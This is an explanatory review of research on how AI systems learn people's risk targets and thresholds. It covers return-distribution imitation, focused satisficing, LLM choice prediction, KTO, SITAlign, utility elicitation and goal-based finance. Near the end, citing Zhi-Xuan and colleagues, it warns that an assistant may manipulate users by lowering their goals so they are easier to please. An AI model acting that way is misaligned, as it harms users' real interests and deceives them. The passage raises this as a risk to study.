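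The system in Lazzati and Metelli's *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) passes the tenant check. It copies the whole distribution of a person's total reward, and its actions can depend on how much reward has already built up. The simplest version counts how often the person took each action in each situation at each running total, then acts in the same proportions. If the running total is the tenant's savings, the system will flip the coin at 900 and take the sure 60 at 950.

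However, it copies what the tenant does without learning why. If the rent rises to 1,100, it will keep behaving as it did before. Its main version also needs to be given the reward in advance, as did the system Lazzati and Metelli tested on members of their lab.

Their measure of success, the Wasserstein distance, can also be small when the copy misses a target that the person meets. It measures how far results would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the rent is 1,000, and a tenant always ends the month with 1,000 while the copy always ends it with 999. The distance is only 1, but the copy can never pay the rent.

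A stricter measure, total variation, would detect the difference, but Lazzati and Metelli prove that using it can require an enormous number of demonstrations. In the worst case, with 11 situations and 7 steps, even 999,999 aren't enough to guarantee a close match. A system given the rent could avoid much of this difficulty by matching only the tenant's chance of paying it.

### How focused satisficing works

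All these systems either copy a person's behaviour or treat it as the best the person could do, apart from noise. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that the behaviour was good enough. Its main example is a video game about landing a spacecraft on the moon. A beginner may be happy with a slow, jerky landing, and a system that treats it as nearly ideal will learn to land the same way.

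They describe what a person finds acceptable as a set of aspirations. Each aspiration combines a way of adding up penalties, for things such as distance from the landing pad and spin, with a limit that the total must stay below. An aspiration can apply to the whole flight or only part of it. A flight is acceptable if it meets every aspiration. The set can differ between demonstrations, for example because the player has improved or is tired.

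The system never learns these aspirations. It relies on a simple argument instead. The demonstration was acceptable, so a landing with no more of any cost must also be acceptable, however the person weighs the costs against each other. The system therefore tries to beat the demonstrations on every cost at once. Subdominance measures how far it is from doing so:

$$\text{subdominance}(\xi,\tilde\xi)=\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \alpha_k\,(f_k(\xi)-f_k(\tilde\xi))+1\big)$$

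Here f_k(ξ) is cost k for the system's attempt, and f_k(ξ̃) is the same cost for the demonstration. The 1 adds a safety margin, which shrinks as α_k increases.

Suppose a demonstration landed 4 units from the pad with a spin of 3, and both values of α are 1. The system then has to land at least 1 unit closer, with a spin at least 1 lower, to avoid a penalty.

| Attempt | Distance from pad | Spin | Penalty for distance | Penalty for spin | Subdominance |
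|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better on both by the full margin | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly better on distance | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Very accurate but spinning more | 1 | 3.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Training the online version repeats four steps:

1. The system makes some attempts with its current policy.
2. It compares each attempt with the demonstrations and finds those it has not beaten by the full margin on every cost.
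3. It calculates the subdominance of each attempt.
4. It adjusts the policy to make attempts with high subdominance less likely.

Shah and colleagues start this process from a policy trained only on the recorded demonstrations. Another version compares short sections of flights, so the system can learn from a good landing at the end of a poor flight.

They prove that an attempt with zero subdominance is acceptable if the person's costs depend only on the features in the system and more of any feature is never better. They also give a guarantee for new demonstrations. If the final policy fails to beat 30 of 100 independent demonstrations by the full margin on at least one cost, its attempts should be acceptable about 70% of the time on average. The proof also places mathematical conditions on the behaviour the system can produce.

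Beating a demonstration on every cost is enough to make an outcome acceptable, but it isn't required. The pilot who gave the demonstration in the table might have been happy with the very accurate landing despite its extra spin. The system penalises that landing because it hasn't learned the pilot's limits, so it also can't predict which trade-offs a person would accept.

### Results of focused satisficing

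The most favourable result comes from non-experts playing the lunar-lander game with a joystick. The online version of focused satisficing scored 193 on average, compared with 173 for the players' own demonstrations. The five rival methods scored between −75 and −569. But four other versions of focused satisficing that Shah and colleagues tried scored 6, −25, −76 and −487. The result therefore depends heavily on the version, and each average comes from only three training runs.

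They also tested the methods on five simulated tasks, with demonstrations from computer policies. For each method, they calculated how often it did at least as well as a demonstration on every cost, which made it certain to be acceptable. They then divided this by how often one demonstration did at least as well as another on every cost. A value above 1 means the method did better than a typical demonstration. The table shows the best of the five rival methods and the best of the five versions of focused satisficing.

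| Task | Best rival | Best version of focused satisficing |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 2.24 | 2.68 |
| Lunar lander | 0.02 | 2.24 |
| Hopping robot | 6.40 | 1.63 |
| Running robot | 3.99 | 1.93 |
| Walking robot | 8.73 | 2.15 |

Rival methods met the standard more often on all three robot tasks, but no single rival did well on every task. The online version of focused satisficing was above 1 on all of them. Versions of focused satisficing had the highest or joint highest score on every task except the hopping robot.

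A high rate of acceptability didn't always mean good performance. On the simulated lunar lander, the version that learned its own costs from comparisons between demonstrations had the highest rate, 2.24, but scored −269, while the demonstrations averaged 113. Adding up costs over time can also make a failed attempt look better than a successful one. In an example from Shah and colleagues, every step costs 10 until the task is complete. A demonstration that succeeds after four steps costs 40, an attempt that succeeds after six costs 60, and one that fails after three costs 30. Shah and colleagues correct for this by artificially lengthening short attempts.

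None of these tests shows that the system can distinguish someone who satisfices from someone who performs badly. Shah and colleagues deliberately used poorly trained computer policies, which had no aspirations and performed imperfectly because they lacked skill. The human players may have had aspirations, but their worst flight scored −419, which the player probably didn't find acceptable. In a better test, researchers would ask skilled players only to land safely, then ask them whether they would accept the system's landings.

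### Language models as predictors of risky choice

A language model might predict people's choices without a designer specifying a utility curve, because it was trained on so much text about how people behave. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*. They asked five models from 2024 to predict which of two gambles a person would choose, using 9,831 problems from the choices13k dataset.

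When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the higher average payoff. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule, and of 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions followed the average payoff less closely, but their correlation with people's choices also fell, to 0.48. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were closer to what people had chosen.

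Liu and colleagues got similar results when they asked models to predict one person's choice and when they asked for the share of people who would choose each gamble. Asking only about one person could have produced part of the gap. If 60% of people choose the gamble with the higher average payoff, the best guess about any one person is that they will choose it too, so a model could make this guess every time even if it had learned that people vary.

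Agreement was closer when the models inferred preferences from choices. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those people made from the same choices. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, so designers who check a system's inferences by asking whether they seem reasonable may approve wrong ones.

Training a language model on human choices can help it predict them. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice (2024)* notes that an early LLaMA model predicted risky choices poorly without such training. Liu and colleagues cite other work in which a language model trained on choices13k predicted about as well as simpler machine-learning models.

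The focus on average payoffs can persist after training. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), researchers rewarded a small Qwen model for explanations that helped it predict people's choices. A summary of its reasoning listed expected value 6,495 times and prospect theory 113 times. These counts show what the model wrote about, which may differ from what determined its predictions.

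Other recent studies looked at the gambles that models choose for themselves. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models chose between a gamble and a sure amount. The table shows how often four of the models took the gamble.

| Model | Gamble has the higher average | Gamble has the lower average | Averages are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 27.8% |
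| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% | 26.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.2% | 8.6% | 38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% | 31.6% |

These models mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff and were somewhat cautious when the averages were equal. In a different task, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found larger differences. Some GPT and Gemini models were more risk-averse than people, while Claude and DeepSeek models sought risk. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither expected utility nor cumulative prospect theory described the choices of a small Gemma model.

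A model's own choices don't show what it expects people to choose, so these results can't settle whether newer models still overestimate how closely people follow average payoffs. The problems in choices13k also list only payoffs and probabilities. A language model could be told that a tenant owes 1,000 and has 900, which the driving and cup-stacking systems could not. It would be easy, and more informative about targets, to test whether the model then predicts that the tenant will choose the coin flip, and whether its prediction changes at 950.

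### Training on ratings

Suppose developers use people's ratings to train an assistant. It advises people who can either take a sure 50 or flip a coin for 100 or nothing. Of these people, 60% need at least 40, so they should take the sure 50. The other 40% need at least 60, so they should flip the coin. None of them tells the assistant how much they need.

In standard training on pairwise ratings, each person compares the two pieces of advice. Under the Boltzmann rule, a 60–40 split makes the reward for recommending the sure 50 higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This gap looks the same as a weak preference that everyone shares, but each person has a strong preference and the two groups disagree. If people state their target in the prompt, the reward can depend on it, and the system can learn to give each group the right advice.

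A reward learned from pairwise ratings can represent a threshold when everyone has the same one. If all users need at least 40, they will reject advice that gets them 39 and be indifferent between 41 and 50, so the learned reward will have a step at 40. But if users' targets are spread between 0 and 100, the steps average into a slope, and the reward looks like an ordinary utility curve.

Ethayarajh and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built prospect theory into the training method itself. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation. Raters don't compare answers but mark each one as good or bad, which resembles Simon's division into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Training then maximises the average of this value:

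$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big) & \text{for an answer marked good}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r)\big) & \text{for an answer marked bad}\end{cases}$$

The reward r is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability of giving the answer to the original model's. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the new model's own answers. σ is a smooth S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, β controls its steepness, and λ_D and λ_U set the weights on good and bad answers.

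The reference point therefore describes how far the language model has changed, not what the user needs. A user's threshold affects only whether an answer is labeled good or bad. Someone who needs 40 will mark 5 and 39 as bad and 41 and 500 as good, so the labels don't record how close each answer was to the threshold. The curve has no jump at the user's threshold, and its shape is the same for every user.

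KTO also handles the two groups of users differently from pairwise training. If 60% of people mark the sure 50 as good and both weights are 1, the average value of recommending it is 0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s, where s = σ(β(r − z₀)). This value rises with s, so training keeps making the recommendation more likely. The resulting assistant would tell everyone to take the sure 50, leaving the 40% who need 60 with no chance of getting it.

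Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or outperformed pairwise methods on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. They measured the quality of the models' answers, so this result doesn't show that the raters' choices about risk follow prospect theory.

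## How a learning system can represent targets, thresholds and satisficing

A system that advises people about risk needs to represent why their choices change at a threshold, as well as where, because people with the same threshold can need very different kinds of help depending on the reason.

### Four causes of the same threshold

Suppose a freelance translator finds work through an AI assistant, takes one job a month and never accepts less than 1,000 for it. This behaviour could have at least four causes.

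| Cause | Why 1,000 matters | What a helpful assistant should do | What should change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A need set by the world | A loan payment of 1,000 is due every month | Protect the chance of making the payment, and look for a cheaper loan | A change in the payment |
| A goal the person endorses | The translator wants to save for a course | Help reach the goal, and point out what it costs in time or risk | A change of mind |
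| A shortcut for a hard problem | Comparing pay, hours and risk is difficult, so the translator looks only at pay | Do the full comparison and show the result | An easier way to compare jobs |
| Stopping at good enough | The translator takes the first job that pays 1,000 | Keep searching and show the better jobs | A change in how tiring it is to search |

In all four cases the translator accepts a job at 1,100 and turns down one at 900, so the assistant can't identify the cause from these choices. It would have to see what the translator chooses when the loan payment falls, or when all the jobs appear side by side. Even then, the causes can overlap. The translator may have set a minimum of 1,000 because of a loan and kept it out of habit after repaying the loan.

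Assumptions about how people think can narrow the possibilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention (resource rationality). Under this assumption, a translator might skip a long calculation but wouldn't reliably pick the worst job. The assumption helps explain shortcuts and early stopping, but it doesn't separate a need from a goal, because pursuing either is sensible.

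### A model with a hidden target

A system can represent a threshold by combining a smooth utility function with a bonus for reaching a target that it can't observe. If X is what the person ends up with, the value of an option at time t is:

$$V_t(X)=\mathbb{E}[u(X)]+J\,P(X\ge T_t)$$

Here u is the smooth utility function, J is the size of the jump and T_t is the target at that time. This is the formula of Diecidue and Van De Ven with a target that can move. The system also needs a rule for how the target moves. For example, the target might usually stay where it was, but be likely to change when a bill does. If z_t stands for everything the system knows about the person's situation, the probability of a series of choices c₁ to cₙ is:

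$$P(c_1,\dots,c_n)=\sum_{T_1,\dots,T_n}\ \prod_{t=1}^{n}P(T_t\mid T_{t-1},z_t)\,\frac{\exp(\beta V_t(c_t))}{\sum_{c'}\exp(\beta V_t(c'))}$$

For each possible history of the target, the system multiplies the probability of that history by the probability of the observed choices under the Boltzmann rule, then adds up the results. A full version would also treat u, J and β as uncertain.

An example shows how such a system could tell a moved target from a new attitude to risk. Suppose a person has always taken a sure 50 over a coin flip for 100. The system believes that the target is 40, the jump is worth 40, β is 0.1 and u(x) is x. The sure 50 then scores 90 and the coin flip 70, so the person should take the sure 50 with probability 0.88. One day the person flips the coin, which has three possible explanations:

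- Nothing has changed, and the choice was a mistake. The probability of flipping was 0.12.
- The target has risen to 60. The sure 50 now scores 50 and the coin flip 70, so the probability of flipping was 0.88.
- The person has started to like risk, and u(x) is now 0.016x². The sure 50 scores 80 and the coin flip 100, so the probability of flipping was again 0.88.

The system then adds 20 to every payoff, so the person chooses between a sure 70 and a coin flip for 120 or 20. A person with a target of 60 should now take the sure amount, while a person who likes risk should still flip the coin. The table gives the probability of each explanation after each choice.

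| What the person does | Nothing changed | Target rose to 60 | Person now likes risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new choices | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Flips the coin for 100 | 35% | 32% | 32% |
| Takes the sure 70 after the payoffs rise | 49% | 45% | 6% |
| Flips the coin again at the original payoffs | 11% | 78% | 11% |

If the person had flipped the coin after the payoffs rose, the probability that they had started to like risk would have been 78% after only two choices.

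A system that knows the person's situation can learn the target from fewer of these choices. Suppose the system had seen a bill rise from 40 to 60 that morning, and had therefore assigned a 50% probability to a higher target and 40% to an unchanged one. The person's choice on the first coin flip alone would then have raised the probability of a higher target to 76%.

When a target applies to a total built up over many steps, the system must also track the running total. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and they control this growth by rounding each reward to a grid. Near a target, rounding can make a total appear to reach the target when it falls short. If the target is 1,000 and rewards are rounded to the nearest ten, five payments of 199 would count as 1,000, although the person has only 995.

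### Choosing informative questions

The extra 20 in the example distinguished the two explanations because they predicted opposite choices. Varying the person's savings while keeping the offers fixed can do the same. Since a smooth S-shaped curve can produce the same switches as a target, the system should also test a small crossing of the suspected level, such as raising a payoff from 59 to 61. This test requires a good estimate of the target, because a payoff of 61 would still miss a target of 62.

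Finding an unknown target between 0 and 100 to the nearest unit takes about seven yes-or-no answers, even if the person makes no mistakes, while asking "How much do you need?" takes one. For cancer trials that test drug doses, *Defining Utility as a Measure of Preference Under Uncertainty* (2025) recommends finding the reference point for a drug's effectiveness by asking how effective the current standard treatment is. Choices between lotteries then determine only the shape of the curve above and below that point. The same order would suit a financial assistant, which could ask for the target, check it with a small gamble that crosses it, and use the remaining questions to learn the person's attitude to risk.

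Most methods that choose questions automatically try to estimate a utility curve and don't ask about a target. For example, Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, keep every utility curve that fits the answers so far. They find the amount where the highest and lowest of these curves are furthest apart, then ask a question whose answer halves that gap.

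For example, suppose amounts run from 0 to 100, and the utility curve is concave and never more than four times as steep as a straight line. The utility of 25 could then be anything from 0.25 to 1, a wider range than for any other amount, so the first question is whether the person prefers a sure 25 or a 62.5% chance of 100. If they take the sure 25, its utility must be at least 0.625.

Chen and colleagues prove that the set eventually shrinks to the true curve, and in their simulations it shrank faster than under earlier methods. The proof assumes that the person follows expected utility, that the curve never changes during the questions and that its steepness has a limit. The method's main version also assumes a concave curve, and two answers from a person with a target of exactly 60 would contradict that assumption. This person would prefer a 30% chance of 100 to a sure 25, which can't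 reach the target, so the utility of 25 is at most 0.3. On a concave curve, the utility of 75 is then at most 0.9. But the person would also prefer a sure 75 to a 95% chance of 100, which means that the utility of 75 is at least 0.95.

Chen and colleagues also extend the method to S-shaped curves, which could fit both answers by rising steeply between 25 and 75. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) assumes no particular shape, but Chen and colleagues note that nobody has proved this method finds the true curve. Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, choose questions that separate a person's prospect-theory value curve from their distortion of probabilities. They fix the reference point at zero, so if the person's real reference point is 60, the system will bend those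 two curves to fit its effects as well as it can. None of these methods allows for a target that moves between questions.

### Goals as a sum and a probability

Financial advisers already have a way to ask about targets. Das, Markowitz and colleagues (2010), in *Portfolio Optimization with Mental Accounts*, let a client divide their savings into accounts and state, for each one, a minimum return and the highest acceptable chance of missing it. The adviser then picks the portfolio with the highest average return that meets this condition. If returns are normally distributed, the condition is:

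$$H\le \mu+\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\,\sigma$$

Here H is the minimum return, α is the acceptable chance of missing it, and μ and σ are the portfolio's mean and standard deviation. Das and colleagues prove that the client gets the same portfolio as an investor who maximises μ − (γ/2)σ², for some level of risk aversion γ. The table shows their three examples.

| Account | Client's condition | Implied γ | Average return | Standard deviation |
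|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement | At most a 5% chance of a return below −10% | 3.80 | 10.2% | 12.3% |
| Education | At most a 15% chance of a return below −5% | 2.71 | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| Bequest | At most a 20% chance of a return below −15% | 0.88 | 26.4% | 49.1% |

One client can therefore seem to have three attitudes to risk. Many different targets can also lead to the same portfolio. A client who wanted at most a 20% chance of losing any money would get the same retirement portfolio as the client in the table, so a system given only the portfolio can't infer the target.

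The target and the risk-aversion number, γ, lead to different predictions when the market changes. Suppose a client can hold a safe asset that returns 2% or a stock that returns 8% on average with a standard deviation of 20%. A client who accepts at most a 5% chance of a return below −10% will put 45% in the stock, which implies a γ of about 3.4. If the stock's standard deviation rises to 30%, the same condition allows 28% in the stock, but a system that had stored only γ would recommend 20%.

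Das and colleagues calculate that overstating or understating γ by 30% costs a client the equivalent of 0.29 to 0.44 percentage points of return. They assume that clients can state a threshold and a probability more accurately than a γ. This seems likely, since few people have any idea what their γ is, but the simulations measure only the cost of an error, not how often clients make one.

A single condition for each account doesn't cover goals that compete for the same money. Campbell, Capponi and Parashar (2026), in *Portfolio Choice with Competing Precautionary and Accumulation Goals*, model a household that must pay for an emergency whenever one arrives and would also like to pay for something with a fixed date, such as college. The household maximises a weighted sum of the chances of paying for each in full. On the fixed date, if no emergency has come yet, it should pay for college only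 if:

$$\alpha_D\ \ge\ \alpha_R\,\big[V^R(w)-V^R(w-G)\big]$$

Here w is the household's wealth, G is the cost of college, and V^R is the chance of being able to pay for the emergency later. Suppose the weights on college and the emergency, α_D and α_R, are 0.1 and 0.9. If paying for college would cut the chance of covering the emergency from 80% to 60%, the loss is 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. That is more than the 0.1 gained from paying for college, so the household should decline. If the chance would fall only to 72%, the loss is 0.072, which is less than 0.1, so the household should pay.

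In this model, a household can drop a goal but not a need, and being free to drop a goal affects how much risk it takes. In one of Campbell and colleagues' examples, which uses the same weights of 0.1 and 0.9, a household starts with about $36,000 and hopes to pay $124,000 for college in 18 years. A month before the deadline, its expected share in risky assets is about 30 percentage points higher if it can still decline to pay than if it has promised to pay whenever it can. A learner that didn't know about the promise would infer two different attitudes to risk.

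Separate accounts for each goal make the targets easier to state, but they can waste money. Campbell and colleagues estimate that a household with separate accounts needs about $6,000 more to do as well as one that starts with $33,000 in a single pool. *Goal-based portfolio selection with mental accounting* (2025) keeps the accounts separate but lets investors move money between them at a cost. That cost can be higher for moving money from tuition to a vacation than for the reverse.

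### Learning what is acceptable

A system could learn which outcomes a satisficer finds acceptable, how they rank outcomes, or both. Suppose a traveller accepts any hotel that costs at most 120 and is within a 20-minute walk of the station. An assistant that has learned only this rule can stop searching when it finds such a hotel, or report that none is available. It can't predict which of two acceptable hotels the traveller would prefer, or which compromise to suggest if every hotel fails. An assistant that has learned only a ranking can compare hotels, but can't tell whether any of them is acceptable.

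If the traveller stopped at the first acceptable hotel because searching is tedious, the assistant should also learn how the traveller ranks hotels, since it can easily compare hundreds of them. If the traveller doesn't care about anything beyond the two limits, searching further only wastes time.

Matching a person's average results doesn't ensure that each result is acceptable. Shah and colleagues criticize standard inverse reinforcement learning for this, and it is one reason their method, focused satisficing, compares the system with individual demonstrations. Suppose a shopkeeper has equal numbers of quiet and busy days, and might need sales of 40 on quiet days and 80 on busy ones. A system that achieves 60 every day matches the average but falls short on every busy day.

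Thresholds can also guide a language model while it is writing, without any retraining. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents a method called SITAlign that maximises one quality, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above set levels. At each step, the method takes the most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and estimates how the finished reply would score on each quality if it continued from there. It then chooses a token z in state s with probability:

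$$\pi(z\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_0(z\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta_1}\sum_i \lambda_i\,Q_i(s,z)\Big)$$

Here π₀ is the original model, Q_i is the estimated final score on quality i, and β₁ controls how far the method can depart from π₀. The weight λ_i on a secondary quality is zero when the reply is comfortably above the threshold and rises when the reply would otherwise miss it.

An invented example shows how this differs from fixed weights. The harmlessness threshold is −12.

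| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total with equal weights | Total with double weight on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | −20 | 10 | −10 |
| B | 17 | −11 | 6 | −5 |
| C | 6 | −2 | 4 | 2 |

A strict threshold selects reply B because it is the most helpful reply that meets the threshold. No fixed weight on harmlessness would rank it first.

SITAlign's threshold is less strict because its formal condition applies to the average score over possible continuations. Ignoring the pull towards the original model, a system that gave reply A 55% of the time and reply C 45% would have an average harmlessness of −11.9 and an average helpfulness of 19.2. It would meet the condition and beat reply B, although more than half of its replies would be below the threshold. A limit on the average is unsuitable for a need such as a loan payment, where each failure has its own consequences.

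The researchers set the harmlessness threshold at −12 because GPT-4 judged more than 90% of replies scoring at or above that level to be harmless. In their main test, GPT-4 rated SITAlign's replies at least as helpful as the comparison replies more often than it did the best earlier method's, by a margin of 22.3%. These results show that thresholds can improve replies as judged by GPT-4, but not that users become satisfied at −12. The researchers acknowledge that acceptable levels vary between users and tasks. Because the method needs no retraining, users could in principle set their own levels.

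### Serving the target or the interest behind it

Once a system knows a person's target, it still has to decide how much the target should count. Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, study this question with German workers, many of whom retire exactly at the official retirement age. Financial incentives don't explain the clustering. The official age seems to act as a reference point, and the workers may be making a mistake or may really care about it. Reck and Seibold write a person's welfare as:

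$$U^*=u(x)+y+\pi\,v(x,r)$$

Here x is years of retirement, y is money for everything else, and v is the extra gain or loss from comparing x with the reference point r. π is 1 if the comparison reflects a real preference and 0 if it is a bias. A learning system can't infer π from choices, because people behave the same way in both cases.

Suppose a worker chooses how many years before 70 to retire. Retiring x years early is worth 10x − x²/2 and costs 6 a year in lost income, so without an official age the worker would retire at 66. Now suppose that each year worked past the official age feels like an extra loss of 2. If the official age is 63, the worker retires at 64. The table shows how two policies that each raise the actual retirement age to 65 would affect this worker.

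| Policy | Change in welfare if the comparison is a bias | Change in welfare if it is a real preference |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the official age from 63 to 65 | +1.5 | +3.5 |
| Charge 1 more for each year of early retirement, and return the money as a lump sum | +1.5 | −0.5 |

Moving the reference point helps the worker whether the comparison is a bias or a real preference. If it is a bias, the worker retires closer to the best age, and if it is a real preference, the worker also stops feeling a loss. The charge helps only if the comparison is a bias, because otherwise the worker gives up retirement years that they rightly miss. Reck and Seibold prove that, under fairly general conditions, a small move in the reference point changes welfare in the same direction for both values of π, while the effect of a price change can depend on π.

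If this result justified an assistant in persuading people to adopt easier targets, without deciding whether their current targets are mistakes, the same reasoning would support lowering their aspirations without limit. Reck and Seibold recognise this problem in their simplest model, which, taken at face value, implies that the official retirement age should be as high as possible. They show that this conclusion can change if workers also compare their income with a reference point. The version of their paper published in 2026 claims benefits only for local increases in the official age. Their model also has a kink rather than a jump at the reference point, so it doesn't describe a loan payment that a person either makes or misses.

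Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as basic. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a system that learns only the preferences can't determine how they should change in a new situation. If the translator's threshold of 1,000 comes from wanting to stay out of debt, the assistant should drop it when the lender cancels the loan. They propose a three-step model of decisions in which people judge the options by each value separately, combine those judgements where they can, and then act. One way to combine them is to keep some values within limits and maximise the rest, which lets the model represent both a threshold and the reason for it.

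Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that people adapt their preferences to what is available to them, sometimes under oppressive conditions, and that a system built to satisfy current preferences may manipulate those preferences. For example, an assistant could make clients easier to please by lowering their goals.

The main argument for serving the stated target is that the system may be wrong about the interest behind it. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that the translator's threshold is only a habit, and sees a 20% chance that the translator has a loan and would lose 500 by missing a payment. It finds a job that pays 30 more on average than the best safe job but has a 50% chance of paying less than 1,000. The expected cost of a missed payment is 0.2 × 0.5 × 500, or 50, which is more than the extra 30, so the assistant should respect the threshold. It should also ask about the loan, because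 there is an 80% chance that a truthful answer would let the translator take the risky job and gain 30 on average, which makes the answer worth up to 24.

The right answer to the dispute depends on which of the four causes applies. A need deserves full weight because falling short causes a real loss, whatever the person thinks of it. A shortcut deserves little weight once the assistant has done the calculation and the person has understood it. A person who stops at good enough has shown only that searching further wasn't worth the effort. With an endorsed goal, the assistant can explain what the person gives up by pursuing it, but the person decides whether to keep or change it.

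### The case for a plain, flexible utility function

To model a hidden target, the system has to estimate several more quantities, including the target's location, the size of the jump and how often the target moves. With little data, it can easily find a target that doesn't exist. Suppose a person chooses at random between a safe and a risky option at ten different levels of savings. If the system assumes that the person takes the risky option below some level and the safe one above it, and picks the level that fits best, it will match on average about 7.1 of those ten choices but only five of the next ten.

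A plain utility curve often works just as well. In an unchanging market, a single risk-aversion number gives Das and colleagues' client the same portfolio as the stated threshold. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, despite their criticisms, accept that a single reward function can be adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people know how to make the trade-offs. They add that reward functions are useful partly because they are compact. A long list of someone's past comparisons would give little guidance in a new situation.

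As with the tenant's rent, measuring the money left after bills can remove the need for a hidden target. The designer can then add a jump only if it improves predictions of choices the system hasn't seen, including some made after the person's bills or savings change. Personal goals are harder to handle this way because they don't appear in records of bills, so a system that serves them has to ask about or infer them.
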